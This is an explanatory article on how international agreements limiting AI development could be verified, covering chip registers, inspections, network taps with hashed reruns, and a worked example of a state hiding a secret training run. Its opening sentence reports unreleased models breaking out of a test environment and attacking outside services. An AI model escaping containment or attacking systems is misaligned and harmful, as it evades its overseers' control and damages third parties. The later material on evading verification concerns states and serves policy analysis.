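In an incident notice, one government tells another that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. If the models had attacked a Chinese ministry, a quick notice might have helped Beijing tell an accident from an American operation.

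War on the Rocks (2026) cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and the later risk reduction centers as precedents. In 2013 the centers' role grew to include cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

A notice costs almost nothing to send, but it contains only what the sender chooses to admit. A government could keep quiet or describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The receiving government can compare the notice with records from its own computers, so a sender who lies runs some risk of being caught. The receiver can't make that comparison for an incident confined to the sender's laboratories.

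A register of chips would give other states more to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty. Under the treaty, each government would have 120 days to register every group of connected AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days, twice as often as New START required, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

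As with New START's missiles, inspectors who found even one unlisted group of chips would know something was wrong, though it might be a clerical error. The limit of 16 is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run.

Even an honest register could be incomplete, because some governments may not know what chips private owners have. The draft also calls for gathering chips into fewer places, partly so that others could disable them more easily if a state broke the agreement. The register would then also be a list of targets, which might make an honest government reluctant to hand it over.

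Some rules already use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need closer oversight. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that these rules depend on developers reporting their own figures, because there is no technical way to check them.

Under MIRI's draft, if monitors cannot tell whether chips are doing banned work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. Satellites could help confirm this at large sites. The observing state would name a registered data center, and the owner would turn off its chips while satellites recorded the site's fans and heat.

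Faking this would be difficult at a large site, because a cheater would need a hidden second cooling system. An honest owner only has to turn the chips off, though this costs more than opening a garage roof. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, an owner who switched off 100,000 chips for a day would lose $4.8 million of computing.

But inspectors would learn little from a one-day shutdown about what the chips had been doing. A developer can save an unfinished model and resume training the next day. The measure is better suited to an agreement that closes a site for months, because any heat would then be a violation. The owner could still take the chips out of the building and use them elsewhere, so inspectors would want seals or cameras on the doors.

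### Visits and slower cables

Some technical proposals would have each chip report its location, but a state could defeat this by extracting the secret key the chip uses to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could instead count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, and that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

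Counting the chips does not show how their owner uses them, so MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese inspectors in the building whenever a developer wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP. The developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical staff, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. These inspectors would have more access than those at Votkinsk, who could only watch the gates.

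A cheaper approach is to limit what the chips can do. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge updates, while chips that answer questions mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast cables inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve users but could not easily join a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without reading any code.

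SALT II similarly required differences between aircraft that affected what they could do, though Scher and Thiergart do not make this comparison. Unlike the aircraft rules, the cable limit becomes less effective as researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. Some training also consists largely of having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and those attempts may be only text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

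### Checking what the chips compute

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Taps are ordinary commercial equipment. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 tapping and recording devices in Frankfurt. But a foreign government that received a copy of an AI company's traffic could read customers' messages and perhaps steal the company's models.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way round this:

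1. Taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside turn the traffic into hashes, the codes that nobody can work backwards from. The observing state receives only the hashes.
2. The owner keeps the traffic, or a means of reproducing it, and can write a record of what the chips were doing at the time.
3. Later, the observing state picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must put the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
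4. The owner, the observing state and a third party each trust one of these computers. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and reruns the work that supposedly produced it.
5. If the three results agree, the system sends both sides a short verdict and nothing else.

The owner must commit to its records before it knows which ones the other side will choose to check, as host countries did with their warhead counts under New START.

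Both sides need to trust only the simple parts of the design, not a computer chip. One such part is a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the taps, where processors that are not mutually trusted check each other's hashes.

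Cankaya wants a system that owners could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%. These are goals for a working draft, and the complete system is untested. Cables that connect chips during training carry far more data than cables that carry users' questions. Monitoring a training run would therefore require either a boundary around a much larger group of chips or only sampling the traffic inside the group. A cheater could also try to bypass the taps with a hidden cable or radio link, so the building would need guards and sensors.

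A secret run is of little use unless its results can get out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that an observer measure how well an approved computation predicts each piece of output. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the output has little room for a hidden message. A cheater could still send one, but perhaps too slowly for it to be useful.

Observers who rerun a computation to check it may get slightly different results from the same program, because chips can round numbers differently. If observers accept small differences, a cheater can hide something in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. This result covers inference (running a finished model) and does not by itself solve the problem for training.

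Secure hardware would move the checking into the chip or into a sealed box around it. One version, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a protected processor next to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it connects to. Opening the box would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one form in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

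Cankaya doubts the prospects for a jointly trusted AI chip and advises researchers to give such projects low priority. Factories can sabotage chips in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. That record supports Cankaya's doubts, though it is less relevant to a simple device that only measures power.

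Some secure hardware could also switch chips off remotely. MIRI's draft allows for this if compliance is in doubt. A remote switch would make a violation easier to stop, but it would give a government another reason to refuse the equipment, since a rival might find a way to use the switch.

### A declared training run

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. One state has a registered data center with 10,000 H100s, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. All the figures in this example are invented except the speed of the chips. The state declares the following use:

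| Declared use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 5.40 million | 75% |
| Answering users' questions | 1.44 million | 20% |
| Idle | 0.36 million | 5% |

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, the declared run uses

5.4 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

But the state spends only half of the declared question-answering time answering questions. It uses the other half, 0.72 million chip-hours, to train a second, secret model with about 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the limit.

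Inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. They find nothing wrong, because the cheating does not involve extra chips. The count is still essential because, with 1,000 uncounted chips, the state could have done the secret training without falsifying any of its records.

Suppose a busy chip draws 1 kilowatt and an idle one 0.2. The declared use then implies an average of 9.6 MW, while chips that were never idle would draw 10 MW. A good meter at the site could detect that difference, but a satellite estimate could not, because even Epoch's estimates are often wrong by 10% or more. The meter would not show whether there was a secret run, because the chips are equally busy whether they are training or answering questions. Training and answering questions may draw power differently in practice, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power alone could distinguish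 them if a state were trying to disguise its work.

**The reruns.** The observer divides the 6.84 million busy chip-hours into 10,000 equal blocks and reruns 30 at random. The secret training occupies 10.5% of the blocks, and the state has invented records for them. If a rerun always exposes a false record, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.105)³⁰ = 96%.

The 30 reruns need only 0.3% as much computing as the declared work. A separate cluster of 100 chips could finish them in about nine days.

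Cheating more slowly would not help much. If the state falsified only 1% of the blocks each month, it would need about ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The observer would have a 26% chance of catching it in any one month, but a 95% chance over the ten months.

If technical faults spoiled 0.5% of honest reruns, a compliant state would have at least one mismatch in 14% of months, but two or more in only 1%. The cheater would have two or more in about 86% of months. The observer could therefore investigate one mismatch quietly and treat several as serious. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to trace each mismatch to a fault or to cheating, since an observer that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

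The three checks together still leave ways to cheat. The state could report that its chips run at 40% of their top speed when they reach 44%. It would finish the declared training early, and every rerun would match. The time saved would be enough for a secret run above the limit in about 39 days. To detect this, the observer would need to know how fast the declared work could have run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among its open research problems.

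The state could also give a model thousands of practice problems, record them as ordinary use, and put the answers toward forbidden training at another site. The reruns would not catch this, because they would reproduce the answers correctly. None of the three checks would detect a second data center the state had left off the register.

### How the main schemes differ

| Scheme | Main checks | What its authors consider ready |
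|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts, cameras and cable limits, with better devices later | Physical inspections; most other methods need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, three technical and three based on people | Mainly the layers based on people |
| Harack and colleagues | New hardware in data centers and a jointly verified site for confidential checks | Not yet ready for rules on computing |
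| MIRI's draft | Registered sites, resident inspectors and shutdowns | Sufficient now, given political will |
| Cankaya | Network taps and reruns | Many parts on sale, but the system untested |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be able to verify compliance alone, so that the system still works if one fails.

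The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, however. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on employees being willing to talk, so a government that frightens its staff weakens both. Taps and sensors can monitor only the sites that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely" independent, and warn that the technical ones can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

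*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. On these assumptions, states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Part of that effort would go into a data center that both sides had checked, where they could run confidential tests.

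Harack and colleagues also rate how easily simpler agreements could be verified. States could already verify a project in which they pool computing power for a shared goal, because members would see how the project used their contributions. Rules on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

MIRI's draft is much closer to a finished treaty and takes several provisions from earlier ones. It repeats the 1972 ABM Treaty's bans on interfering with national technical means and on deliberate concealment. Unlike the ABM Treaty, it defines national technical means, and the definition includes heat images, signals and "cyber" collection.

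Including cyber collection could cause disputes, because the draft protects only methods that are consistent with international law, and states disagree about which cyber operations are. If a company expelled a foreign agency from its network, one government might call this interference and the other ordinary security. The concealment clause also lacks the ABM Treaty's exemption for existing practices. AI companies already encrypt their traffic and keep many customers' names secret, so the parties could easily repeat the argument over Soviet telemetry.

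A more serious flaw in the draft is that the United States and China could each block challenge inspections of their own territory. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only members at first are those two countries. A veto would still be informative, as the refusal of a modest request is. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, no single member could block an inspection.

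### Would crude measures be enough?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need new technology to verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with access to their buildings, messages, code and computing records. They could question staff and use AI to search the records, but could not change anything.

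Inspectors with that much access could check compliance with rules that satellites and power meters cannot monitor. For example, they might see whether a company was letting AI systems design their successors. Besides rerunning an experiment, they could read the plans for it, which would help establish its purpose, a question the other checks leave open.

The main objection is that the inspectors would learn nearly everything. AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets are already easy for states to steal. This is plausible for some secrets, but a spy who steals parts of a company's work learns less than an inspector with continuous access to all of it. AI Frontiers also compares the plan with American and Russian inspectors counting warheads. But New START's inspectors only counted warheads under covers, and the host country did not have to show them its weapon designs.

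AI Frontiers argues that chip makers' records, backed up by satellite images and electricity data, would give high confidence that nobody was hiding a large project. Gaps in the chip makers' records make this doubtful for a site of 10,000 chips.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that crude technical measures might be enough to slow training temporarily. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer could copy out a newly trained model. Another is to make owners prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their computing. The article's guess is that developers would need at least a year to work around such limits, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

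David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, rejected the whole idea in September 2026. He said that China had already refused to slow down and that the United States could not check any promise China made. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Sacks is right that the United States could not verify most limits from outside, but his statement is too broad if it also covers inspections. Without any new technology, human inspectors could count the chips at a registered site and shut the site down if they could not tell what the chips were doing, though both methods are crude.

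Much of the disagreement is about how much secrecy governments would insist on. AI Frontiers finds a slowdown verifiable now because it assumes that frightened governments would open their companies to each other. Harack and colleagues expect verification to need several more years because they assume that governments would insist on protecting military and commercial secrets. Sacks's remark fits a situation where neither government opens anything. So far, neither has offered the other access on the scale that AI Frontiers proposes.

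### Separating compliance from secrets

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks uses the term "filterability" for what an acceptable monitoring system would need, meaning that the equipment can separate evidence of compliance from everything else it might collect. The inspected state must also be able to check what the equipment recorded, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other information is not enough. This extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single instrument to the whole system.

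The worked example shows why this is difficult. A rival would learn from the declaration alone how long the developer trains its models and how much computing its users need. Reports over several months could reveal how often the developer starts new runs or how often its chips break down. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. It could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

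A filtered system would reveal less. For example, a device might report only that the month's power use matched the declaration, instead of sending the full power record. Cankaya's system is designed to do this by releasing hashes and a short verdict, and it delays or batches the messages to keep their timing from revealing anything. Even so, if the taps produce one hash for each fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes would probably show how busy the data center was. A computer rigged to leak information could also send out one bit with each disagreement it caused, so Cankaya proposes limiting how many disagreements the two sides will tolerate.

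Another possible filter is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a limit while keeping its model, code and data secret. Peigné and colleagues argue that this is possible for the most advanced models. Cankaya treats such proofs, if they become practical, as a later replacement for the isolated computers.

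MIRI's draft agreement protects secrets less well. Its inspectors must protect secrets and pass on only relevant information, but its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. This would help each country reach its own judgement, but it would also give the two states with the most reason to spy on each other everything the body had learned about both.

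The War on the Rocks article also argues that better analysis finds more violations but extracts more secrets from the same data. If states then share less data, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand closer monitoring. The article concedes that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a determined state. This is a strong reason to test the filters before negotiators rely on them, but it does not show that the filters must fail.

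### Where inspection experience is less useful

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University favour a permanent inspectorate for AI, but they identify three limits to applying lessons from arms control.

The first is dual use. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding sarin is therefore enough to establish a violation, while an inspector who finds a trained model still has to judge whether it is dangerous. Some of the chemicals used to make nerve agents also have industrial uses, so inspectors already have to ask what those chemicals are for, but a chemical is much easier to identify than an AI system's abilities.

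Staffing would also be a problem, because an AI inspectorate would have to compete for experts with the companies it inspected. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. Automated checks would reduce the number of experts needed, but somebody would still have to understand why a rerun had failed.

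The third limit is how fast AI changes. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997 because the weapons have not changed fundamentally, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. A cable limit designed for one training method could be useless against the next, and a treaty that could be changed only with every member's approval might always be out of date. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approves them.

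Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, with visits to investigate anomalies, some of which would trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that inspections should not depend on an accusation, because states often hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful friend. An automatic trigger would also avoid the veto in MIRI's draft, but it would make false alarms more serious, since a faulty meter could lead to foreign inspectors entering a military data center.

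### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI. The Associated Press reported that they had made little progress by mid-September. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious discussions could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked for its own companies.

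The two presidents met again in Washington later that month. The American statement announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement said that the countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks notes that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement, and do not limit what either country may build. It treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. States can easily abandon such steps, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

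Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government has explained how this will work or how anyone will monitor compliance. They still have to decide which operations the agreement covers and how much a human must do.

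This promise would be especially hard to check. An outsider cannot see whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or simply approved it, and few armed forces would let a rival read their command records. Harack and colleagues place rules on AI weapons among the hardest agreements to verify. The incident channel would be easier to test, because a government that traced an attack to an AI system in the other country would know whether it had received a warning.

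In August, IFP recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that an American consortium arrange construction of a fully verifiable data center. The steps the two governments announced in September and November do not commit them to either.
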